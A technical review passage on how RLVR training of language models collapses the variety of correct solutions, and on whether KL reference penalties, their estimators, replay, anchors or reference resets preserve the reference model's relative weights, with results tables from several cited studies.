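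The evidence for language models is less direct. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026) measured the variety of correct solutions before and after training. *Echo Chamber* (Zhao, Meterez and colleagues, 2025) tracked which of several answer formats a model used. *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (Huang, Xu and Li, 2026) studied sudden losses of accuracy late in training and attributes them to a loss of reasoning strategies. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) counted the problems that models could solve when given many attempts.

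| Study | Main measurement | β | Does it identify the winner? |
|---|---|---|---|
| d'Aliberti and colleagues | Chance that two correct answers differ | Apparently 0 in the main runs | No |
| Zhao and colleagues | Share of outputs in each format | 0, 0.001 and 0.01 | Yes |
| Huang and colleagues | Accuracy and similarity of gradients | No penalty in three recipes, a penalty in two | No |
| Yue and colleagues | Problems solved within *k* attempts | 0 in their own runs, 0.001 in one comparison | No |

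### ModeBench

D'Aliberti and colleagues built ModeBench, a benchmark of problems with several correct answers. A program checks each answer and identifies which solution it is, so nobody has to judge whether two answers are really different. The last column gives the average number of known solutions per test problem at the easiest of five levels.

| Task | What the model writes | Answers count as the same solution if | Known solutions |
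|---|---|---|---|
| Graph colouring | Colours for the uncoloured points of a graph | They assign the same colours | 6.3 |
| Countdown | An expression that reaches a target number | They differ only in the order of added or multiplied terms | 4.5 |
| Python | A function that returns a factor of each of four numbers | They return the same factors | 229 |
| MathIR | A series of steps that solves an equation | The equation passes through the same states | 5 |
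| PantryPlan | A choice of ingredients that meets nutritional limits | They use the same ingredients | 18 |

If *q(c)* is solution *c*'s share of the correct answers, the chance that two correct answers differ is

$$1 - \sum_c q(c)^2$$

d'Aliberti and colleagues call this pairwise correct-mode diversity, or PCMD. It is 0 if every correct answer is the same solution and 0.8 if five solutions are equally likely. It doesn't depend on the success rate, so a policy that kept the reference's relative weights would keep its PCMD too.

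They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, Falcon3-1B and Qwen2.5-3B on 384 problems per task and tested them on 128 others, usually with five random seeds. Each run made eight passes over the training problems, with 16 outputs per prompt. Their listed training settings include no reference penalty, and they test one in a separate experiment, so β was presumably zero.

Qwen2.5-3B was trained on the five tasks with three objectives: GRPO, Dr. GRPO and MaxRL, which gives correct answers more weight when they are rare. PCMD fell in 14 of the 15 combinations of task and objective. Before training, the model solved 73 of the 128 Python test problems in more than one way. After training with Dr. GRPO, that number was as low as 22. Under GRPO and Dr. GRPO, average PCMD fell by about 99 per cent for the smallest of the three models and by 51 to 65 per cent for the other two.

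PCMD requires at least two correct answers to a prompt, so these averages include new prompts as a model improves. If the new prompts have less varied solutions, average PCMD can fall without any change in relative weights. A follow-up test avoids this by using the same prompts before and after training, with 64 new outputs for each. It covered graph colouring and PantryPlan for all three models trained with Dr. GRPO, and PCMD fell in all 30 runs. This is the best evidence here that training without the penalty fails to preserve relative weights.

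The change was also large. Sampling at temperature *T* divides the log-ratios between next-token probabilities by *T*, so a temperature of 2 would roughly undo training that had only doubled the reference's log-ratios. Before training, Qwen2.5-0.5B had a PCMD of 0.91 on PantryPlan, equivalent to 11 equally likely solutions. After training with Dr. GRPO, its PCMD on that task was at most 0.004 at every temperature from 0.5 to 2.

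In the Python task, concentration can have more than one cause. At the easiest level, no number is above 96, so a function that returns the first of 2, 3, 5 and 7 that divides the number would solve every problem. Each problem's checker rewards all correct functions equally, but a function that works on every problem earns more reward across the training set than one that works on a few. Because prompts share the network's weights, training may favour the general function even if another was more likely on a particular prompt.

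In all five Dr. GRPO runs on this task, Qwen2.5-0.5B went from producing about eight different texts in eight attempts at a problem to producing the same text every time. One run solved every test problem, but the average over the five was only 34 per cent. The repetition also stopped most of the learning, because 98.5 per cent of groups over the whole of training were all correct or all wrong and so gave no signal.

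PCMD doesn't show whether the trained model favours the answer that was most likely under the reference. d'Aliberti and colleagues expect that it does, based on the same softmax model as in the previous section, but a fall in PCMD is consistent with the trained model favouring any answer. They have released checkpoints, so others could run the slope test. A PantryPlan answer is only six binary digits, one per ingredient, so a researcher could calculate the exact probability of all 64 possible answers under the starting and trained models.

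### Concentration in commercial models

d'Aliberti and colleagues also tested seven hosted models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, on the three easiest levels. The models solved nearly every problem but rarely in more than one way. Their average PCMD ranged from 0.142 for Claude Opus 5 to 0.320 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, equivalent to between 1.2 and 1.5 equally likely solutions.

On the hardest graph-colouring problems in this test, all 1,024 of GPT-5.6 Sol's answers were correct. Two answers to the same problem gave the same colouring 95 per cent of the time, compared with about 19 per cent if it had chosen evenly among the valid colourings. Even with 512 attempts per problem, it found on average only 1.7 to 2.6 colourings, depending on the level. On the Python problems, it found between 1.3 and 3.8 solutions out of several hundred.

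These results show that accurate models can be extremely concentrated, but not that reinforcement learning made them so. Testing that would require comparing checkpoints from before and after the reinforcement learning stage. The models may have been just as concentrated after pretraining or supervised fine-tuning, and outsiders don't know all the details of their training.

PCMD also depends on how people use a model. Turning off explicit reasoning raised it from 0.154 to 0.364 for Grok 4.3 and from 0.293 to 0.426 for Kimi K3, but lowered it from 0.226 to 0.145 for GPT-5.6 Sol. PCMD has no obvious link to the reference penalty either. Kimi K3, apparently trained without the penalty, had the second-highest PCMD of the seven models.

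### When one format takes over

Zhao and colleagues could tell which kind of answer came to dominate because they controlled what their models saw in pretraining. They trained models of 150 million and 1 billion parameters from scratch on mathematical text mixed with worked solutions from up to three datasets. Solutions in TinyGSM are Python functions, those in OpenMathInstruct1 put code between special tags, and those in OpenMathInstruct2 are in ordinary language. After pretraining, the models used a mixture of these formats. They were then trained with PPO on school mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for the right answer and 0 otherwise.

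Nearly every model settled on one format, often within a single pass over the training problems. It wasn't always the format the model had used most before training.

| Model | Solutions in pretraining | Most common format before PPO | Format that won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | TinyGSM, four copies of OpenMathInstruct1 | OpenMathInstruct1, 62% to TinyGSM's 28% | TinyGSM |
| 150 million | TinyGSM, eight copies of OpenMathInstruct1 | OpenMathInstruct1, by a similar margin | OpenMathInstruct1 |
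| 1 billion | All three datasets | One of the two code formats | Ordinary language, the least common |

These runs used β = 0.001, and the team saw much the same behavior with β = 0 on several mixtures. At β = 0.01, models trained with PPO kept giving some answers in ordinary language, but those trained with GRPO still converged on TinyGSM's format.

The reversals don't contradict the softmax analysis, which says that the likelier of two *equally rewarded* outputs pulls ahead. Formats are not equally rewarded, because a model makes more mistakes in some than in others. Suppose a policy uses two formats, the first with probability *w*, and succeeds at rates α₁ and α₂. The average advantage of the first format is

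$$\alpha_1 - p = (1-w)(\alpha_1 - \alpha_2)$$

which is positive whenever the first format is more accurate, however rarely the policy uses it. This probably explains the first row of the table, since TinyGSM's format was usually the most accurate for the small models. It doesn't explain the other two, where TinyGSM was the most accurate format at the start and still lost. One possibility is that accuracy in the winning format improved faster once training began.

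It is also uncertain which format was more common among the reference's *correct* answers, and the slope test depends on this. In the first row, OpenMathInstruct1's format was 2.2 times as common as TinyGSM's. If TinyGSM's was more than 2.2 times as accurate, it already accounted for more of the correct answers before PPO began.

*Echo Chamber* also reports a smaller observation that comes closer to a choice between equally rewarded outputs. Zhao and colleagues pretrained one model only on TinyGSM, whose functions begin by repeating the question inside quotation marks. The model at first mixed single and double quotation marks, then settled on one kind during PPO. The code produces the same result with either kind, so the reward didn't directly favor one over the other.

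The way training reuses samples also seems to affect how much a model concentrates on one format. In each round of expert iteration, the team collected a model's correct answers, removed duplicates and trained the original model on them again from the start. The resulting model shifted only slightly towards one format, but it was also less accurate than the one trained with PPO, so the comparison doesn't show that a model can avoid concentration without losing accuracy.

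### Strategy collapse

Huang and colleagues make the stronger claim that concentration eventually destroys accuracy. They trained Qwen and Phi models with five recipes: GRPO, DAPO, GSPO (a variant of GRPO that clips whole responses), GRPO with a KL penalty, and GRPO with a Jensen–Shannon penalty. In all five, accuracy rose for a while and then dropped abruptly. When asked for different approaches, the collapsed models seemed to have lost access to strategies they could use before.

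They define two outputs as belonging to the same strategy if reinforcing one makes the other more likely and both respond similarly to updates on other outputs. To check this definition, they had DeepSeek-V4-Pro label the solution methods in correct answers to MATH-500 problems. Outputs with the same method reinforced each other much more strongly than outputs with different methods.

During training, they tracked concentration indirectly. Let *v* be the gradient of an output's log-probability with respect to the model's logits. For a group of *G* outputs, their index is

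$$\frac{\lVert \sum_i v_i \rVert^2}{\sum_i \lVert v_i \rVert^2}$$

The index is about 1 if the gradients are unrelated and *G* if they are identical. In the plotted GRPO run, it crossed a warning threshold of 1.013 early in training, well before accuracy fell. It may be a useful early warning, but it doesn't measure how many strategies a model uses, because outputs can have similar gradients when only their wording is similar. It also doesn't show whether the surviving strategy was the most probable one under the reference.

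The theoretical explanation is less convincing, because a policy can be accurate without using many strategies. Huang and colleagues argue that two theorems eventually conflict. One states that training concentrates each prompt's probability on a single strategy, and the other gives a minimum number of usable strategies for a given accuracy. But a policy that always solves a quadratic equation by factoring can be right every time, and GPT-5.6 Sol was always right on graph problems while using little more than one colouring for each.

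The second theorem, as stated, allows this. It assumes that every strategy starts with probability at least ρ, so a prompt can have at most 1/ρ strategies. The bound holds only up to a constant that may depend on ρ, and that constant can be large enough to cover the whole difference between one strategy per prompt and 1/ρ. Collapse may well accompany concentration in these runs, but the theorem doesn't show that concentration must lead to collapse.

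According to a third theorem, a KL penalty cannot reliably prevent concentration. The theorem assumes that each strategy has a fixed reward. Suppose the reference uses two strategies equally often, and one succeeds 80 per cent of the time and the other 40 per cent. If those success rates are the fixed rewards and β = 0.04, the optimal policy would use the better strategy e¹⁰ (about 22,000) times as often as the other.

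When the policy can change which outputs it writes within a strategy, however, the optimum removes the failures from both strategies and uses the two strategies in a ratio of about 2 to 1, the same as among the reference's correct answers. The theorem may describe training before success rates change, but it does not describe the penalised optimum over complete outputs.

### What pass@k can show

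Yue and colleagues used pass@k, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts, to compare base models with the same models after reinforcement learning. Their tests covered mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models scored higher with one attempt, but the base models caught up and then overtook them as the number of attempts reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts.

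They also ran six reinforcement learning algorithms with no KL term. During one run, single-attempt accuracy (pass@1) on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, while pass@256 steadily fell. Adding a KL penalty with β = 0.001 left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower.

A crossover doesn't by itself show that training makes solutions less varied, though many readers take it that way. Pass@k on a single prompt depends only on the success rate for that prompt, so a crossover requires at least two prompts, as in this invented example.

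| Model | Success on easy problem | Success on hard problem | Average pass@1 | Average pass@128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.96 |
| After training | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.45 | 0.56 |

The trained model is nearly three times as accurate with one attempt and much worse with 128, because it has almost stopped solving the hard problem. These figures don't depend on how many correct solutions each problem has. Other results from Yue and colleagues fit this explanation. On Minerva, training a 7-billion-parameter model increased both the number of problems it solved nearly every time and the number it never solved. On the 2024 AIME, a base model could solve almost all the problems that its trained version could.

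A fall in pass@k can still be an indirect sign of concentration across prompts. Suppose a model can solve most equations by factoring, but can solve the rest only by completing the square. If it learns to use factoring on every equation, it will fail on the rest. Pass@k alone can't distinguish this from a general loss of skill on hard problems.

A high pass@k also doesn't rule out concentration. On ModeBench, GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly perfect pass@8 after formatting errors were corrected, but much weaker models had higher PCMD.

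### Does reinforcement learning shrink what a model can solve?

The crossover started a dispute about whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to solve new problems. In 2025, Nvidia's ProRL project argued that it can if training lasts long enough. ProRL kept a KL penalty and periodically reset its reference, so its result is only weak evidence about training with β = 0.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) attributes the limit partly to problems that a model never solves, which give it nothing to learn from. The proposed method samples many attempts to find problems at the edge of the model's ability, then uses a teacher to guide the model on a few of them. Once some attempts succeed, ordinary reinforcement learning can reinforce the new reasoning.

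This improved pass@256 more consistently than ordinary RLVR did. That is good evidence against the idea that a base model sets a permanent limit on reasoning, but the new reasoning came partly from the teacher. Yue and colleagues had already found that training on a stronger model's solutions could raise the whole pass@k curve.

Ordinary training doesn't always lower pass@k either. d'Aliberti and colleagues tested this on six standard sets of problems, with 32 attempts at each problem.

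| Problem set | Base model | After Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.894 | 0.889 |
| AMC23 | 0.875 | 0.767 |
| OlympiadBench | 0.628 | 0.546 |
| Minerva | 0.474 | 0.491 |
| AIME 2024 | 0.367 | 0.333 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.200 | 0.211 |

The drops on AMC23 and OlympiadBench are substantial. The other changes are small, and each AIME set has only 30 problems, so one problem changes the score by 0.033. Zhao and colleagues likewise found that pass@64 fell slightly on the kind of problem they trained on and rose on AIME problems. After reinforcement learning, a model often can't solve some problems that it could previously solve given many attempts, but how many depends on the test and the method.

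### More solutions, or more ways to write one?

A common measure of variety, the number of different correct solutions found in a fixed number of attempts, can rise even as the relative weights become more uneven, because it also depends on the success rate. In the running example, the reference finds an average of 1.03 different correct solutions in eight attempts. After training with the softmax policy gradient to 90 per cent success, the policy finds 1.63, even though A is now 6.6 times as likely as B instead of twice as likely. A policy with the same success rate that had kept the two-to-one ratio would find 1.94.

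d'Aliberti and colleagues saw the same effect. The average number of different solutions in eight attempts sometimes rose after training because the model had become more accurate, while the number beyond the first fell for every model size. A user who wants several correct answers might prefer the trained model in such a case, but it still hasn't preserved the reference's weights.

The exceptions on PCMD itself are weaker. PCMD didn't fall in one of the 15 comparisons for Qwen2.5-3B, or for some combinations of task and model size. On some tasks there was little variety left to lose, or too few correct answers to measure it.

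A model can phrase one method in many ways, or use several methods with fixed wording for each. Huang and colleagues give an example of the second from a model trained with their own technique, which deliberately balances strategies. Of ten answers to a problem about a geometric sequence, three simplified powers and seven multiplied everything out. Answers that used the same method were more than 95 per cent alike. The ten answers would therefore seem much less varied if judged by wording than by method.

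Even an automatic check depends on someone deciding which solutions count as different. On ModeBench's Python task, returning 2 and returning 41 as a factor of 82 count as different solutions, although both come from 2 × 41. d'Aliberti and colleagues trained a model to retain several solutions, and at the second difficulty level it found 0.43 more of them in eight attempts than an ordinary trained model. When they counted such pairs of factors as one solution, the advantage shrank to 0.08.

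ModeBench's training prompts also ask for an answer without any reasoning, and a PantryPlan answer is only six digits long. Such short answers make solutions easy to identify, but they leave out the long chains of reasoning that RLVR is mostly used to train. In a long chain, a model can start with one method, abandon it and finish with another, which makes it harder to tell which solution it used.

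## Does restoring the penalty preserve the reference's weights?

A strong reference penalty can keep much of the reference's variety, but a weak one often fails to preserve the reference's relative weights. Any positive β is enough to preserve them in theory, but in practice the model may be unable to represent the ideal policy, training may not reach it, and the penalty in the code may differ from the one in the formula. The experiments mostly measure variety or accuracy, so they test the weights only indirectly.

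### A model that cannot represent the ideal policy

For small β, the ideal policy is close to the reference conditioned on success. To sample from that distribution one token at a time, a model must multiply each token's reference probability by the chance that the reference would succeed after that token, then rescale. Estimating that chance can be as hard as solving the problem. Dymetman cites work showing that for some simple checkers, no standard language model can match the ideal policy exactly.

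He illustrates the problem with an example small enough to calculate exactly. An output is a sequence of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, so there are 27 possible outputs. The checker accepts the nine whose first and last tokens match. The reference succeeds about 35 per cent of the time and only mildly favours some sequences over others. The policy's one limitation is that its last token depends only on the middle token, so it can't directly make the last token match the first.

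Dymetman trained this policy with the reverse KL penalty at several values of β, using exact gradients.

| β | Entropy | Most likely sequences |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.52 | 000 (37%), with the rest spread widely |
| 0.2 | 1.10 | 000 (63%), 111 (20%), 222 (14%) |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 000 (97%), 020 (1.7%), 010 (0.5%) |
| 0.05 | 0.06 | 000 (99.3%) |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 000 (99.6%) |

The reference conditioned on success has an entropy of about 2.0. At β = 0.2, the policy mostly repeats one token three times, which it can do by copying the previous token. At β = 0.1 and below, it nearly always writes the same sequence. Eight randomly generated references gave a similar pattern, with an average success rate of 99.6 per cent and an average entropy of 0.23 at β = 0.02.

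Dymetman's explanation is that when β is small, any gain in success outweighs a large KL divergence, and memorising one correct sequence is the easiest way to succeed. He points out that the same handicapped model can get much closer to the ideal policy. Its best fit by forward KL has a divergence of about 1.0, compared with 6.3 for the collapsed policy. But this fit succeeds only 39 per cent of the time, so few developers would want it.

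The handicap also explains only part of the collapse. This model can always be right while using three sequences. For example, it can always start and end with 0 and choose the middle token freely, which gives 000, 010 and 020. It can also give those three the same relative weights as the reference, which lowers the KL divergence without lowering the success rate. The policy at β = 0.1 uses exactly these sequences but writes 000 about 57 times as often as 020, although the reference's weights are only mildly uneven. Training therefore didn't reach the best policy available at that β. The handicap accounts for the loss of six of the nine correct sequences, but the collapse from three to one comes from the optimisation.

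### Training that does not reach the ideal policy

Dymetman also removed the handicap, so the model could represent the ideal policy exactly. Gradient ascent from the reference still collapsed when β was small. He attributes this to the steep rise in success early in training, which moves the policy towards a single output before it gets near the ideal mixture. Starting from a policy already trained at a moderate β substantially reduced the collapse.

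The running example shows why a small penalty is slow to undo early drift. Suppose each output has its own logit and the policy is almost always right. If *R* is the ratio of A to B, the exact gradient of the reverse KL penalty changes the log-ratio at a rate of about

$$-2\beta\,\pi(A)\,\pi(B)\,\log\frac{R}{2}$$

The penalty always pulls the ratio back towards two to one, but the pull is proportional to B's probability, so it fades as B becomes rare. Without the penalty, the softmax gradient makes A about 59 times as likely as B by the time success reaches 99.9 per cent. The reward is then still pushing the log-ratio up at a rate of 0.00097. A penalty with β = 0.04 pulls it down at about 0.0044, which is enough to reverse the drift. With β = 0.001, the pull is only 0.00011, so the ratio keeps growing even though the optimum is still two to one.

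The reward gradient eventually shrinks toward zero as failures become rarer. Even with no reward gradient, the penalty at β = 0.001 would need about 1,000 times as long to bring the ratio back from 59 to 4 as the initial rise in success from 18 to 90 per cent took. GRPO makes the imbalance worse late in training because dividing by the standard deviation increases the reward gradient but not the penalty gradient.

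This also suggests why warm starts help. At β = 0.25, the ideal policy succeeds 92 per cent of the time, with A twice as likely as B. If training reaches this policy before the developer lowers β, few failures remain to push the ratio away from two to one.

### The penalty in the code

GRPO's estimate of the KL divergence is one of three in common use, which researchers call k1, k2 and k3. Let δ be an output's probability under the reference divided by its probability under the policy. In Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, the estimators are

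$$k_1 = -\log\delta, \qquad k_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(\log\delta)^2, \qquad k_3 = \delta - 1 - \log\delta$$

GRPO uses the k3 estimator. The k1 estimator also equals the reverse KL on average, but it varies more from sample to sample and can be negative. The k2 estimator is biased but close to the right value when the two models are similar.

A good estimate of the divergence doesn't necessarily give the right gradient. The exact gradient of the reverse KL is

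$$\nabla\,\text{KL}(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\,\nabla\log\pi(y)\right]$$

Each sampled output's contribution to the policy gradient should therefore have a weight of −log δ. The two ways to apply an estimator can produce different weights. PPO usually subtracts β times k1 from the reward and treats the result as a fixed number, which gives exactly this weight. GRPO instead adds k3 to the loss and differentiates it directly.

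| Method | Weight on each sample | Average gradient when samples come from the current policy |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | −log δ | Reverse KL |
| k1 in the loss | 1 | Zero |
| k2 in the loss | −log δ | Reverse KL |
| k3 in the loss | 1 − δ | Forward KL |

The second row is misleading, as Liu and colleagues point out, because its penalty doesn't pull the policy toward the reference. The reference's probability doesn't depend on the policy's weights, so it drops out when the trainer differentiates k1, and the remaining gradient is only noise.

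For k3, the 1 in the weight also averages to zero, because the policy's probabilities always sum to 1. The rest gives

$$-\sum_y \pi(y)\,\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi(y)}\,\nabla\log\pi(y) = -\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y) = \nabla\,\text{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}, \pi)$$

This is the gradient of the forward KL. Liu and colleagues describe the k3 loss as a biased, first-order approximation to the reverse KL. Both descriptions are right. When the policy and reference give an output similar probabilities, log δ is close to δ − 1, so the k3 weight is close to the reverse KL weight. The weights differ greatly when the probabilities are far apart. For an output 1,000 times as likely under the policy as under the reference, the reverse KL weight is 6.9 and the k3 weight is 0.999. For an output one-thousandth as likely, the weights are −6.9 and −999.

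The forward KL has the same ideal ratio of A to B as the reverse KL, so the change of direction doesn't by itself explain why weights are lost. On average, the forward KL protects rare answers better. In the softmax example, the k3 loss raises B's logit at an average rate of β(0.06 − π(B)), which doesn't fade as B disappears. But almost all of this increase comes from samples of B. If B's probability has fallen to one in a million, B appears in about one in every 62,500 groups of 16, with a weight of about −60,000. A real training run would probably end before B appeared, and if B did appear, such a large update could destabilise the run.

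### A penalty on each token

GRPO also applies its penalty separately to each token, which changes what the penalty preserves. The full KL divergence of a text is a sum over tokens, and the choice of an early token affects all the later terms. With k1 in the reward, PPO can attribute those later penalties to the early token. A token-by-token loss treats the preceding text as fixed, so it leaves out the early token's effect on later penalties.

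Suppose the reference tries factoring in half its attempts and completing the square in the other half. Factoring succeeds 20 per cent of the time, and completing the square succeeds 60 per cent of the time. Completing the square is then three times as common among the correct answers, and the ideal policy for the full penalty would keep that ratio.

Now suppose training with a token-level penalty removes nearly all the later mistakes. Both first tokens then lead to success, so the reward no longer favours either, and the penalty pulls their probabilities back to the reference's even split. The policy ends up using the methods equally often, which matches the reference's weights among all attempts rather than among correct ones.

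### Corrected gradients

Reusing samples introduces another error, because after the first update in a round they no longer come from the current policy. To correct for this, a trainer should multiply each sample's contribution by ρ, the sample's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated it. GRPO uses this ratio in the reward term but leaves it out of the penalty.

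In *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose using ρ × k3 instead. They derive matching losses for both directions of KL in their framework, Regularized Policy Gradient (RPG). Liu and colleagues also recommend correcting penalty losses for old samples.

Multiplying by ρ changes more than the treatment of old samples. If the trainer differentiates through ρ as well, the derivative has an extra term, and when the old and current policies are equal the weight becomes

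$$(\delta - 1 - \log\delta) + (1 - \delta) = -\log\delta$$

The correction therefore turns the forward KL gradient back into the reverse KL gradient, even for fresh samples. This makes the code match the formula and avoids the enormous k3 weights on rare outputs. But it also brings back the reverse KL's weakness: its pull on B fades as B becomes rare. The correct gradient is easier to reason about, but it may not preserve the reference's weights any better.

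Zhang and colleagues report that RPG scores up to 6 points higher than DAPO on the 2024 and 2025 AIME. RPG also changes the clipping and periodically updates the reference, so the gain may not come only from correcting the penalty.

### ModeBench with a reference penalty

D'Aliberti and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether a penalty keeps several correct solutions in use. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B using Dr. GRPO with a penalty on distance from the starting model, at β = 0.001, 0.01, 0.04, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. They compared this with mode replay, which stores one correct example of each solution found during training and keeps training on all of them equally.

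These are the results they give for the strongest penalty. PCMD is the chance that two correct answers to a problem differ.

| Task and method | PCMD | Pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| PantryPlan, β = 0.3 | 0.931 | 0.825 |
| PantryPlan, replay | 0.557 | 0.797 |
| MathIR, β = 0.3 | 0.099 | 0.207 |
| MathIR, replay | 0.039 | 0.816 |

On PantryPlan, the starting model's PCMD was 0.91, so the strong penalty preserved all of the model's variety. Training without a penalty removed nearly all of it. A reference penalty can therefore prevent the loss of variety in a real language model, but PCMD alone cannot show whether each solution kept its original weight.

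The penalty also beat replay on the Python task. On graph colouring, replay gave a better combination of accuracy and variety than any tested value of β. Averaged over the three tasks where d'Aliberti and colleagues could measure the starting model's variety, a penalty that matched replay's variety gave lower accuracy.

Some of that loss is unavoidable at such a high β. At β = 0.3, the ideal policy's odds of success are only 28 times the reference's, so a problem that the reference solves once in 1,000 attempts would be solved 27 times in 1,000. The same limit matters little on problems the reference often solves. A strong penalty is therefore most useful where the reference already has many correct solutions and finds them fairly often. The value that worked on PantryPlan is also 300 times the β in *DeepSeek-R1*, so its success there is little evidence that the penalties in large training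 runs would work too.

### Measuring both directions of KL

In *ARMOR*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a penalty could stop accuracy from declining late in training. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DAPO and no penalty until its score on the 2024 AIME peaked at step 140. They then continued training from that checkpoint, using it as the reference, with β set to 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 or 1.

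Without a penalty, the AIME score began to fall immediately, although the training reward kept rising. Values of β up to 0.1 only delayed the decline. At β = 1, the score was stable but stopped improving. The team saw the same pattern with k2 in the loss as with k3, so the choice between them doesn't explain the failure.

After 100 more steps, they measured the KL divergence in both directions. Increasing β greatly reduced the reverse KL, but the forward KL fell much more slowly. They conclude that the policy was losing solutions the reference used, and that the reverse KL penalty did too little to prevent it.

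That is plausible, but the forward KL also grows when a policy makes fewer mistakes. In the running example, if a policy keeps A twice as likely as B while its success rate rises from 90 to 99.9 per cent, its reverse KL rises from 1.24 to 1.71 and its forward KL from 1.44 to 5.19. The gap between the two widens from 0.2 to 3.5, even though the relative weights of A and B stay the same. To find out whether the policy had dropped correct solutions, the team would have to measure the divergence among correct outputs only.

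The proposed remedy, ARMOR, replaces one output in each group of 16 with a correct answer sampled from the reference, called an anchor. It also calculates the clipped ratios for a mixture of the policy and the reference, which allows larger changes to tokens to which the reference assigns high probability. Finding the anchors requires four reference attempts per question, which increases sampling by about 25 per cent.

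| Model | 2024 AIME at best DAPO checkpoint | After ARMOR |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37.1 | 43.0 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 37.0 | 48.1 |

An anchor is a successful response sampled from the reference. In the running example, a third of the anchors would be B, however rare B had become under the policy. This keeps B in training, which a penalty on the policy's own samples cannot do once B stops appearing. It doesn't preserve the ratio of A to B, because A is still more common among both the anchors and the policy's samples. Huang, Wu and colleagues also found that pass@16 on three mathematics benchmarks stayed level or rose slightly on average, but pass@k doesn't measure relative weights.

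### Where the samples come from

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, compared training with a reverse KL penalty, a forward KL penalty and no penalty. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write database queries for questions from the BIRD dataset. They tested the trained models on BIRD, on Spider's questions about other databases, and on mathematics.

The forward KL method, DPH-F, splits the training questions in advance. If the starting model solves a question in at least six of eight attempts, DPH-F stores a correct answer from that model and trains the policy to keep that answer likely. This applies to 2,248 of the 8,958 questions. DPH-F trains on the rest with the ordinary reward and no penalty. A related method, DPH-JS, uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which accounts for both directions of KL.

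The mathematics column is an average over six benchmarks, with between 8 and 64 attempts per problem. GRPO and DAPO had no penalty here.

| Training | BIRD, one attempt | BIRD, 16 attempts | Spider, one attempt | Spider, 16 attempts | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4 | 75.0 | 71.0 | 93.2 | 60.4 |
| GRPO | 58.5 | 67.7 | 73.0 | 80.6 | 52.4 |
| DAPO | 60.0 | 69.0 | 71.1 | 76.7 | 52.6 |
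| Reverse KL, β = 0.01 | 60.0 | 71.8 | 71.0 | 80.6 | 48.5 |
| DPH-F | 60.4 | 71.6 | 77.4 | 85.7 | 61.0 |
| DPH-JS | 62.8 | 72.4 | 76.0 | 84.1 | 60.2 |

DAPO is the closest comparison for the reverse KL run, as both used the same clipping limits and sampling method. The penalty made no difference to single-attempt accuracy on BIRD and raised the 16-attempt scores by 2.8 points on BIRD and 3.9 on Spider. It lowered the mathematics average by 4.2 points. The forward KL method did much better on Spider and mathematics, and its mathematics scores were close to the untrained model's.

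Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the direction of the KL divergence, but their methods also differ in which questions they apply the penalty to and whether those questions still earn a reward. The reverse KL run also follows the standard GRPO code. If that means using the k3 estimator in the loss, its average gradient on fresh samples is also that of a forward KL. The important difference may be that DPH-F trains on samples from the starting model, so it can keep training on an answer that the policy has stopped writing, whereas GRPO's penalty can act on that answer only if the policy writes it again.

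A test of solution styles comes closer to measuring relative weights. The team built a starting model that wrote database queries in five styles, trained it, and sampled 32 answers to each question. After GRPO with the ordinary penalty, most answers were in a single style. After training with the forward KL method, the model still used several styles. This is good evidence that a penalty at a typical strength can fail to keep a model's variety. It doesn't show whether the forward KL method kept the original proportions, or whether the style that dominated under GRPO was more accurate than the others.

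One stored answer cannot show how often the starting model used A and B for the same question. Rehearsing one answer per question can preserve those proportions only through similar questions whose stored answers use different methods. When Li and colleagues rehearsed only questions that the starting model had solved in all eight attempts, they kept all eight answers, which give more information about the proportions.

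Rehearsing more questions can also hold back learning. When DPH-JS rehearsed all 8,958 questions and also trained on them for reward, its 16-attempt score on BIRD rose to 76.6, above the untrained model's 75.0, but its single-attempt score fell to 57.4, below that of ordinary GRPO. ModeBench showed a similar trade-off.

### Resetting the reference

DeepSeek-R1-Zero and ProRL kept a KL penalty but periodically replaced the reference with the current policy. According to Liu and colleagues, ProRL used the k2 estimator in the loss, so the penalty's gradient on fresh samples was that of the reverse KL.

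If training reached the exact optimum before every reset, the original ratio would survive. Each stage would multiply all the correct outputs by the same factor, exp(1/β). After *n* stages, the policy would be

$$\pi_n(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{n\,r(y)/\beta}$$

This is the optimum for a single run with a penalty of β/*n*. Ten stages at β = 1 would produce the same policy as one stage at β = 0.1, and A would still be twice as likely as B.

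In real training, the policy drifts before it reaches the optimum, and resetting the reference then makes that drift part of the target. Suppose A has become 6.6 times as likely as B when the developer replaces the reference. From then on, the penalty pulls the policy towards a ratio of 6.6 instead of the original 2. If B has almost disappeared from the policy by then, it is almost absent from the new reference too.

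Small changes can therefore accumulate. Resets divided DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training into 26 stages. If the ratio of A to B had grown by 10 per cent in each stage, it would have risen from 2 to about 24, even though the policy was never far from its current reference.

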